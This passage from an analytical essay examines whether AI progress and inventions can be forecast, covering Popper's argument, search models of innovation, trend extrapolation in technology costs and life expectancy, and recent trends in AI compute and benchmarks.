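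People who think the present approach is sufficient mostly treat additions to it as part of the same approach. In the spring of 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. He expected it within a couple of years, in an uneven form that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. In September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he said it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. A few days earlier Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best.

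Altman has a point. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in the spring that AGI already existed, but R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Brockman and LeCun could both turn out to be right, because Brockman's prediction is about work at a computer and LeCun's best examples are cars and robots.

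The evidence from 2026 favours Brockman's side on work done at a computer. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. The doubters can point to a large gap in physical skills, and in learning from little experience, that remains after a great deal of scaling. Neither observation is enough to predict what happens next.

### A stalled approach and a stalled field

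The leading doubters who say language models will stall do not believe that AI will stall, though many readers treat the two claims as the same. Sutskever told an audience at the University of Toronto that AI will one day do everything people can (TechRadar, *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*). LeCun expects the next breakthrough to come from world models. Chollet co-founded a company in 2025 to combine neural networks with programs that write programs. They accept the first step of the three-step argument for some capabilities but reject the second, since they are working on the missing methods themselves.

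Suppose someone is 80% sure that language models will not reach human level by 2040, and thinks that if they don't, there is a 40% chance some other approach will. The overall chance of human-level AI by 2040 is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40, or 52%. So a firm sceptic about language models can still think human-level AI is more likely than not by that date. If the chance for the alternatives is 10% instead, the total falls to 28%. The chance for the alternatives depends on how good they are, so criticism of language models does not change it.

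Investors have backed the alternatives heavily. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years, including $8 billion for Sutskever's company. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. The money makes it more likely that someone will find a better method, if one exists, but a well-funded successor can still fail, as X-ray lithography did despite IBM's billion-dollar investment.

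The prospects of the two approaches are also linked. Enthusiasm for language models helps fund the chips and data centres that a rival method would need, so a serious stall in their progress could make investors less willing to fund anything in AI. But language models that never reach human level might still be good enough at programming and mathematics to speed up the search for their replacement.

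## Whether inventions can be predicted at all

Anyone who gives the rivals of language models a 40% chance of success is forecasting inventions that don't exist yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we cannot use scientific methods to predict how knowledge will grow. His argument works against one kind of forecast, but AI forecasters mostly make other kinds.

### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to predict the course of history from laws of historical development. He set out the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, quotes:

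1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

He then concluded that no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for prediction, and that historicism collapses.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Popper defended the second by arguing that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today, with good grounds, would already have made it. Popper admitted that this argument was not a proof, but said he had a proof, which he published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a predictor needs time to work, so it cannot get the result of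 a future calculation before doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he extended this to whole societies, concluding that they cannot scientifically predict their own future knowledge.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that predicting a "radical conceptual innovation" makes no sense. He imagined a Stone Age conversation in which one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The first person explains what a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle will be, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because explaining it has already meant inventing it. Ballor quotes the passage in *Tempering predictions of progress*.

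MacIntyre's argument applies only to "radical" inventions, which require new concepts. Ballor was writing about a speech in which Bill Gates forecast advances in speech recognition, touch screens, and tablets that recognise handwriting. All three are now common, but the argument does not apply to them because they combine existing concepts in new ways. It also does not apply to the Wrights' aeroplane, since people had discussed wings and engines long before 1903.

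The wheel is also unusual because a good description is almost enough to make one. People can often describe an invention in outline, as Babbage did with his computing machine, without knowing most of what they need to build it.

### Is the second premise true by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise follows from how he defines future knowledge. If the term means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now, and a correct prediction would not count as future knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

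Popper's defenders can reply that past discoveries have surprised people so often that more surprises are almost certain. The article accepts this and expects more surprises. But Popper's argument, amended this way, relies on a forecast about the growth of knowledge, that unforeseen discoveries will continue. If past experience can support that forecast, it might also support a forecast of how often such discoveries will occur.

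Dallas Baptist University's outline of MacIntyre's book, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, lists statistical regularities among the things he thought people could predict, so he seems to have left room for statistical forecasts of invention. Ballor likewise writes that we can predict statistically that radical innovations are likely, but not what they will be.

### Four things one might predict

A forecaster in 1977 who wanted to know about chip-making in 1995 could have tried to predict four different things.

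| What to predict | Example | Does the argument rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The content of an invention | How lens makers will get past an aperture of 0.167 | Yes, if the solution needs a radically new idea |
| That some invention will solve a given problem | Somebody will print details smaller than one micron | No |
| The rate at which inventions come | How many improvements to lenses, resists and focusing will arrive each decade | No |
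| The combined effect of the inventions | The smallest detail that factories will print in 1995 | Only if the effect depends on which inventions come |

Popper's conclusion about history is strongest for the last row. Many combinations of better lenses and better resists would have led to similar chips. But nobody in 1930 could have worked out how nuclear weapons would change relations between the great powers without anticipating nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938. Popper limited his claim to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence.

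People wanting a problem solved is one reason to expect that some invention will solve it. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* gives this as a partial reply to Popper, arguing that people try to achieve what they want, so their wants influence research and therefore future knowledge. Newcomb, however, thought that inventors do not solve the problems people have always wanted to solve. Wanting an invention is weak evidence by itself that it will come. The institute's own wish list includes tiny organisms or robots that mine coal and trees that mature in a few years, and the institute acknowledges that nobody knows whether either is possible.

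Better evidence comes from inventions that several people made independently. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) counts six inventors of the thermometer, five of the electric telegraph and four of photography. *Progression of the Inevitable* concludes that once the supporting technology exists, the next step will emerge "as if on cue".

Suppose an invention has an average of three successful inventors, each working independently. The chance that nobody succeeds is then e⁻³, or about 5%, and the chance that two or more people succeed is about 80%. If the average is one, the chance that nobody succeeds is 37%. So repeated invention is a sign that the invention would have come even if its famous inventor had failed. But lists like Kelly's contain only problems that somebody solved, so they can't show that the next invention a forecaster predicts is inevitable.

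### A search whose rate is predictable

The strongest reply to Popper is a model in which the average rate of progress can be calculated even though no single invention can be predicted. The economist John Muth proposed it in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) to explain why the cost of a manufactured product tends to fall in a regular way as total output grows. Typically, the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, 2009). Muth assumed that people search at random among a fixed population of possible methods, trying a new one at each step and keeping it if it costs less than the best so far.

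Suppose they have drawn *n* methods and no two cost the same. Each of the *n* is equally likely to be the cheapest, because they all came from the same population in random order. So the chance that the latest one is the cheapest, and therefore sets a record, is 1/*n*. This holds whatever the distribution of costs. The average number of records in *n* draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

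which comes to about 5 records in the first 100 draws, 7.5 in the first 1,000 and 14 in the first million.

To find how fast the cost falls, we need to know how common very cheap methods are. Suppose that for small costs *c*, the chance that a draw costs less than *c* is *a* × *c*^γ, where *a* and γ are constants. This is a power-law lower tail, and a larger γ means that very cheap methods are rarer. The chance that all *n* draws cost more than *c* is

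(1 − *a* *c*^γ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n* *a* *c*^γ)

The median of the lowest cost is the value of *c* that makes this one half:

*c* = (ln 2 / (*a* *n*))^(1/γ)

The lowest cost therefore falls in proportion to *n*^(−1/γ). If γ is 3, doubling the number of draws multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, close to the typical 80%.

McNerney and colleagues give an intuitive explanation for the case where costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best cost so far is *c*, the next draw beats it with probability *c*, and when it does, the best cost halves on average. Each halving makes the next improvement half as likely. The average lowest cost after *n* draws is exactly 1/(*n* + 1).

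### What more research does to the curve

If researchers draw the same number of methods every year, progress slows, because each doubling of the total takes twice as long as the one before. Steady progress requires research effort to grow exponentially. Suppose effort and the total number of draws both double every two years, and γ is 3. The cost then halves every six years, and a new record arrives about every three years on average. The table compares this with what happens if effort stops growing today.

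| Years from now | Cost if effort keeps doubling every two years | Cost if effort stays at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 50 | 69 |
| 12 | 25 | 58 |
| 18 | 12.5 | 52 |

The cost and effort columns fall at the same rate at first, so a forecaster who looked only at cost would be slow to notice that effort had levelled off.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a model of this kind to explain why the number of researchers in American industry had grown for decades while the number of patents they produced stayed roughly constant until the mid-1980s and productivity growth did not rise. If each new record is harder to find than the last, exponentially growing effort can produce a constant flow of inventions.

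It is hard to tell from past data whether time or effort drives a fall in cost. When output grows exponentially, a cost curve fitted to the date has nearly the same shape as one fitted to cumulative output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. The forecasts would diverge if output stopped growing, and the choice between them would matter most then.

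### When the population of methods changes

Muth's model makes what Popper called a conditional prediction. If people keep drawing methods at a known rate from a fixed population, costs will fall along a known curve. Popper had no objection to such predictions, but he thought that unconditional ones, such as the date of an eclipse, are possible only for isolated systems that repeat themselves. To get from Muth's curve to a date for AI, a forecaster must also assume that the draws will stay independent, the amount of research will stay predictable, and the population of methods will not change.

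An example shows how badly the last assumption can fail. Suppose the costs of known kinds of method are spread evenly between 50 and 100. After 1,000 draws, the best will cost about 50.05. The field is depleted, since further searching can save at most 0.05, and the next draw has only a 0.1% chance of saving anything. Then a scientific discovery that no analysis of those draws would have predicted opens a new population, with costs spread evenly between 20 and 100. The first draw from it has a 38% chance of setting a record, and it could cut the cost by more than half.

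Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, built such changes into the theory. In their model, applied research searches a given distribution and basic research shifts it. If effort on both is constant, technology eventually advances at the same rate as basic knowledge. This repair is sensible, but it makes long-range forecasts depend on predicting the rate of basic discoveries, the kind most likely to involve radically new concepts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) similarly criticises Muth's model and its successors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

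### How records actually arrive

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested the idea of independent draws on 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, ranging from superconductors and protein structures to Formula 1 racing. For AI, they used the results of 10,439 algorithms on 385 tasks. In all nine fields, records accumulated faster than ln *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, but more slowly than in proportion to *n*.

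Records also came in bursts. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. In Muth's model, the time since the last record would not help predict the time until the next.

Yin and Wang reproduce these patterns with a model that assumes two kinds of attempt: radical ones, which start from scratch, and incremental ones, which change a single component of the best solution so far. After an incremental attempt succeeds, the search moves to another component, where improvements are easier to find. In this model the number of records grows roughly as *n*/ln *n*.

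The rate of records is less predictable when they come in bursts. Ignoring constant factors, the number of records after 10,000 attempts typically differs from the average by about a third of that average. If records came independently at the same average rate, the difference would be about 3%. So two similar fields may progress at very different speeds only because one had a run of luck early on.

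The rate of new records also depends on whether competitors can see the best solution so far. In a series of programming contests, entrants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading entries as when the organisers withheld them. Yin and Wang expect a similar difference between AI developers who publish their methods and those who keep them secret. A rate measured while a field was open may therefore be too high for a period of secrecy. Counting records also leaves out how large each improvement was, which can matter even more for a forecast.

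### Many small improvements or a few large ones

The total of many independent small improvements is easier to predict than the total of a few large ones. Suppose AI researchers try 100 ideas a year, each with a 20% chance of working, and every success cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance by 5%. Over ten years they can expect 200 successes, which would make training about 28,500 times more efficient. The number of successes has a standard deviation of about 13, so training will probably become between 15,000 and 55,000 times more efficient.

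Now suppose they try only one idea a year, again with a 20% chance of working, but each success is worth 100 of the small ones, a gain of about 170-fold. On average they would have two successes in ten years, and two would again give a gain of about 28,500-fold. But there is an 11% chance that none of the ideas works and a 27% chance that only one does. So in more than a third of cases the gain is 170-fold or less, while three successes would give a gain of nearly 5 million-fold.

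McNerney and colleagues found a similar contrast in an extension of Muth's model. In their version, changing one component of a technology also changes the cost of the components linked to it, and engineers keep the change only if the group's total cost falls. The technology's total cost falls steadily when several components share the slowest rate of improvement, because their ups and downs average out. If a single component is the bottleneck, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply.

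Genewein and colleagues put algorithmic progress in AI at about threefold a year over the past decade, and cite a 2025 estimate of about sixfold for modern models. They attribute the gains largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If they are right, the total gain should be fairly predictable as long as researchers keep finding small improvements at the same pace.

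In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations from that period one by one in small models, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than a further factor of ten, which leaves most of the estimated gain unexplained.

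Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared models of increasing size. The transformer had replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, and its advantage grew with compute. With this effect included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer.

The scaling law *L* = *E* + *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ shows how this can happen. Suppose an old method has *b* = 0.05, a new one has *b* = 0.06, and *E* is the same for both. To match the new method at compute *C*, the old one needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.06/0.05), or *C*^1.2. The new method's advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.2, or about 1.6-fold for every tenfold increase in *C*. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, measured algorithmic progress would continue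 at 32% a year even if nobody invented anything else.

A smooth curve of algorithmic progress is only weak evidence for a steady supply of small inventions. Some of the progress may come from one large invention whose benefits grow as developers spend more on compute, and that progress would stop if spending levelled off.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because small improvements can matter most in small models while the transformer matters most in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate, since nobody has trained an LSTM with as much compute as the largest transformers. The period they studied ends in 2023, before developers began to train models extensively with reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show whether progress since then has come from small steps or large ones.

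### Can AI models predict discoveries?

Popper meant his argument to apply to calculating machines as well as to people, and researchers can now test how well such machines predict scientific advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, across eight disciplines, into more than 17,000 questions. They put the questions to six AI models and scored each model on advances that came after its training data ended. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, the newest model tested.

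| Task | Result for GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a described advance will happen by a given date | 49% correct | 50% by chance |
| Choose which of four approaches will lead to the advance | 79% correct | 25% by chance |
| Propose an approach that would work | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real approach |
| Predict the month of the advance | 6.5 months late (median) | 4 to 26 months late across the six models |

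One question was about painkillers. In December 2025 researchers reported a type of drug that strengthened the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by the end of 2025 and predicted that it would happen in November 2029. It also chose a mechanism other than the reported one from four options.

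The multiple-choice questions do not test Popper's claim about content, because the question's writer has already supplied the future idea. The open question is closer to what Popper had in mind, and on it the models did much worse at matching what scientists went on to do. Scores rose between the older GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, from 2.2 to 3.3 for similarity to the real approach and from 2.4 to 4.9 for novelty. A proposal that differs from the real approach may also work, so a low similarity score does not necessarily mean that the model failed to invent something.

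Models did poorly at predicting whether an advance would happen partly because of how Wu and colleagues wrote the questions. Some questions described the real finding and others described an altered version of it, so a model had to predict fine details of an experiment to answer well. That is much harder than predicting that somebody will find a safer painkiller.

The late dates are also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. Every advance in the test had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the correct date was always within about seven months of that cutoff. Several years might be a reasonable forecast for a typical hard problem, but the test includes only problems that scientists solved early. A forecaster who gave the average date of these advances every time would have scored 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5.4,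 but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

A question about the future avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, and every model predicted a later date. This is a fair example of bias, although one question cannot establish that the bias is general.

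Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions and 67% of the multiple-choice ones correctly, compared with 52.5% and 40% for GPT-4o. The people answered after many of the advances had happened, and some may have partly remembered the answers despite instructions to skip any advances they recognised. On the full set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 53% and GPT-5.4 scored 79%, so it is unclear whether people still forecast AI research better than the best models do.

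## How far a trend can be extended

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, depended on lenses, resists and light sources that nobody had described in 1975. A forecaster could still extend the trend that year without describing them, because the previous decade's growth had also depended on inventions that few people foresaw at its start. The past rate already included the effect of such inventions, so the forecaster only had to assume that they would keep coming at a similar pace and with similar effects.

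Trend extrapolation means extending a past rate of change without saying what will sustain it. The main argument for it is that a forecaster who only adds up the remaining gains from known methods is in effect assuming that new ones will contribute nothing, which is a strange guess if they have contributed in every past decade. But extrapolating also means assuming that methods nobody has described will sustain the past rate, and that rate supports the assumption only while the conditions behind it last. In Muth's search model, for example, costs keep falling steadily only if research effort keeps growing.

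### How S-curves add up to a straight line

A single technology usually improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Overall progress can continue at a steady rate if a new technology starts to improve quickly as the old one slows. Computers have used electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits in turn. Genewein and colleagues report that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or about 37 billion-fold in total.

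Suppose each technology eventually makes computing 100 times cheaper, and the midpoints of successive curves are ten years apart. The total gain *G* is then

log₁₀ *G* = Σ 2 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *t*ᵢ)/3))

where *t*ᵢ is the year in which technology *i* has delivered the first tenfold of its gain, and the 3 sets how many years the steep part lasts. Each term climbs from 0 to 2. The average improvement is 100^(1/10), or 1.58-fold a year. The actual rate stays between 1.54 and 1.63, because one curve steepens while another flattens. On a logarithmic graph the total looks almost straight.

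An engineer who studied the current technology at its midpoint would correctly conclude that it had only a tenfold gain left. Someone extending the trend would predict a 10,000-fold gain over the next twenty years, and would be right if successor technologies kept arriving. If none came, annual improvement would fall from about 58% to 24% within five years of the midpoint and to 5% within ten, a slowdown that no one could have predicted from the straight trend line before the midpoint.

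The clock speed of processors rose for decades, then levelled off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. Chip-makers put several processors on each chip instead, and computation per dollar kept growing. In 2000, extending the trend in computation per dollar would have given a roughly correct forecast, but extending the trend in clock speed would not. A broad measure such as computation per dollar is usually safer to extend because engineers have more ways to improve it.

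### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well cost trends continue. They collected records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. They modelled the rest as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in *y*, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if the cost falls unusually far one year, the next forecast starts from the new, lower cost and does not return to the old trend line.

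The forecaster estimates μ as the average change over the last *m* years, then extends it *h* years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes *hK*² to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also imprecise, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by *h*, which contributes *h*²*K*²/*m*. The total is

variance = *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

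With ten years of data, the bracket is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5 for a five-year forecast and 10 + 100/10 = 20 for a ten-year one. The typical error grows with the square root of the bracket, so it is about 1.6 times as large at ten years as at five. Once the forecast period is longer than the data record, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the underlying rate.

The table applies this to solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10% a year (μ = −0.10, *K* = 0.15). It assumes ten years of data and sets today's cost at 100. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the range.

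| Years ahead | *h* + *h*²/*m* | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 61 | 40 to 91 |
| 10 | 20 | 37 | 19 to 72 |
| 30 | 120 | 5 | 1 to 26 |

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts as if from various past dates, each based on only five yearly changes and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to come in runs, as did bad years, and correcting for this made the model fit well. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

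These results are good evidence that cost trends last for a decade or so, but the choice of technologies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Farmer and Lafond decided which 13 technologies to drop by looking at the full records, including years that the forecasts were supposed to predict. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. A forecaster at the start of the nuclear industry could not have known to leave it out.

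A trend can also break because progress speeds up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, reports a statistical test suggesting that progress sped up after 2010. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress.

### Simple models against experts

Experts might forecast better than these models because they know what is in the laboratories. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared actual costs in 2019 with experts' forecasts and with the forecasts that simple models would have produced from the data available at the time. Some of the models extended a trend over time, and others related cost to the total amount built. No forecast reached more than ten years ahead.

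The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both the models and the experts were too pessimistic. According to the researchers' CMCC article, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, costs fell below both median forecasts for five of the six technologies.

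Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six technologies are not six independent tests, and the same comparison in another field or decade could come out differently. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

Experts may also hesitate to forecast a steep fall in prices even when the record supports it. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% drop in ten years, although the price of solar power had already fallen that fast. He also thought that shortages of materials could limit how far prices fall.

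*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that a curve fitted to 1,100 expert forecasts put battery packs for electric trucks at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. It also reports that each doubling of total production has cut the price by 28%, and that production has grown by 60% a year. Extending both trends to 2050 would give a price of about 30 cents and yearly production about 200,000 times today's, which is absurd. The article's projection for 2050 is $27, which requires only about four more doublings of total production. The link between price and production may well last, but production cannot keep growing at its past rate for that long.

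Experts are more useful when a technology has not been built in quantity, because there is no trend to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Analysts then look up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. For solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs.

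### The limits to life expectancy

Demographers have argued for a century about whether life expectancy will keep rising or reach a ceiling. Life expectancy is the average age at which people would die if the death rates of a given year lasted throughout their lives. In 1928, when it was about 57 years in the United States, the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach and concluded that life expectancy would never exceed 64.75 years. He made his estimate "in the light of present knowledge" and assumed there would be no radical innovations.

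Dublin did not have figures for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of women outside the Maori population had already reached 65.93 years in 1921. So his ceiling was too low even for the medicine of his own time.

*In search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) allowed for much more progress. It calculated that curing the major degenerative diseases would reduce overall mortality by 75%, but still considered it highly unlikely that life expectancy would exceed 85. It also said that people aged 50 should not expect more than another 35 years unless there were major breakthroughs in controlling ageing itself. Life expectancy at 50 for Japanese women passed that limit in 1996 without such a breakthrough, so the forecast was wrong even allowing for its exception.

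Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, collected the ceilings on life expectancy that experts had published between 1928 and 1990, and found that they were broken an average of five years after publication. Women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen in almost a straight line, by three months a year, from about 45 years in 1840 to almost 85. Oeppen and Vaupel suggested extending the line, which would take the record to 100 in about six decades. They assumed that medicine, income, nutrition and sanitation would together keep producing gains at the same average pace, without saying which treatments would be responsible.

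Their opponents, Olshansky and colleagues, also extended a trend. In 2001 they projected the American death rates of 1985 to 1995 forwards and found that life expectancy in the United States would not reach 100 until the 26th century, as Haycock reported in BioWorld Today. The two forecasts are about different populations, but most of the gap of some 500 years comes from the choice to extend 160 years of world-record life expectancy or ten years of death rates in a single country.

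### Why the rise slowed

*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply to Oeppen and Vaupel, divides the past rise in life expectancy into phases. Gains came quickly while medicine was defeating infectious diseases, and more slowly once they depended on treating heart disease. According to the reply, future gains will depend on innovations whose form and timing nobody knows.

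Arithmetic explains much of the slowdown. If 15% of children die before age five and would otherwise live about 60 more years, saving all of them adds roughly nine years to the average lifespan. If only 0.3% die, and would otherwise live 80 more years, saving them adds about three months. Death rates cannot fall below zero, so no medical discovery can repeat the earlier gain from saving young children.

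Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years from one birth year to the next. For those born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years, and no birth year is forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100.

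Most of these people are still alive, so the result depends partly on forecasts. But in Switzerland, which the researchers examined in detail, 70% of the slowdown comes from ages below 20, and the deaths at those ages have already happened. Doubling the predicted fall in future death rates raises the Swiss figure from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well below the earlier 0.52. Some of the methods had also underestimated the gains of people born between 1919 and 1938. Those errors were smaller than the slowdown the methods now predict, though for one method the error was 79% as large as the slowdown.

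The slowdown is uneven. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) analysed 450 regions of Western Europe. Women's life expectancy rose by an average of 72 days a year in the 1990s but only 40 in the 2010s. In the leading tenth of regions, the yearly gain fell less, from 60 days to 44. Bonnet and colleagues take these steadier gains as a sign that longer lives remain possible. But 44 days is only about half of the three months a year in Oeppen and Vaupel's line.

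| Forecast | Assumption about future medicine | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928 | no radical innovations | life expectancy of at most 64.75 | New Zealand women had passed it in 1921 |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | no breakthrough in controlling ageing | at most 35 more years at age 50 | Japanese women passed it in 1996 |
| Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002 | gains continue at the average pace since 1840 | a record of 100 by about 2060 | gains have slowed |
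| Andrade and colleagues, 2025 | death rates follow existing trends at each age | no birth year from 1939 to 2000 averages 100 | unknown for decades |

A breakthrough against ageing could still restore the old pace of life expectancy gains. Gains also slowed in several rich countries in the 1960s, before better prevention and treatment of heart disease started a new rise. Olshansky and colleagues argued in 2024 that radical life extension this century is implausible. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* quotes a reply from Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing. He accepted the evidence that large further gains would require fundamental breakthroughs, but objected that the paper gave no grounds for calling them implausible. That is a fair criticism of the paper's title, though the paper itself says its limits are not "brick walls".

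The straight line was a better guide than the ceilings for most of the twentieth century. It became less reliable when one of the main sources of gains ran out, which anyone could have foreseen by splitting the total into gains at each age.

### Current trends in AI

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute for AI grows tenfold a year. This combines yearly growth of 1.5-fold in computation per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending on AI hardware, and threefold from algorithmic progress, which multiply to 11.25 and are rounded down to ten. The first two rates alone give 3.75-fold growth, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs.

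The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 13-fold a year since 2023, depending on the estimate. Part of this fall comes from competing sellers giving up profit, which they cannot do indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues therefore use a more cautious estimate, that the underlying cost of computing falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices were still falling quickly in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

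Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of AI ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, but GPT-6 Astra had come out only about two months before. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record later in November.

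Epoch AI described the November result as above the earlier trend, but one or two strong releases cannot show whether the trend has become steeper. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a favourable shock raises every later forecast by the same amount and changes the estimated rate only slightly. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind attributed another above-trend score, by its Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. If that is right, part of the acceleration came from an input that cannot keep growing so quickly.

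The records behind these trends also differ greatly in length. The table gives *h* + *h*²/*m* for a ten-year forecast of each trend. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula only on costs, and the series differ in noise, so the last column shows only how much a short record adds to the uncertainty.

| Series | Recent rate | Years of data | *h* + *h*²/*m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5-fold a year | about 60 | 12 |
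| Compute of the largest training runs | 4-fold a year | about 10 | 20 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 13-fold fall a year | about 3 | 43 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | about 2 | 60 |

### Inputs that cannot keep growing

Growth in spending will probably have to slow first. Suppose developers now spend $500 billion a year on AI computing. If that grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach $49 trillion a year after five years and $122 trillion after six, about as much as the whole world economy now produces. Starting with a tenth as much would delay this point by only two and a half years. A better AI method would not remove this limit unless it made the economy grow at an unheard-of rate.

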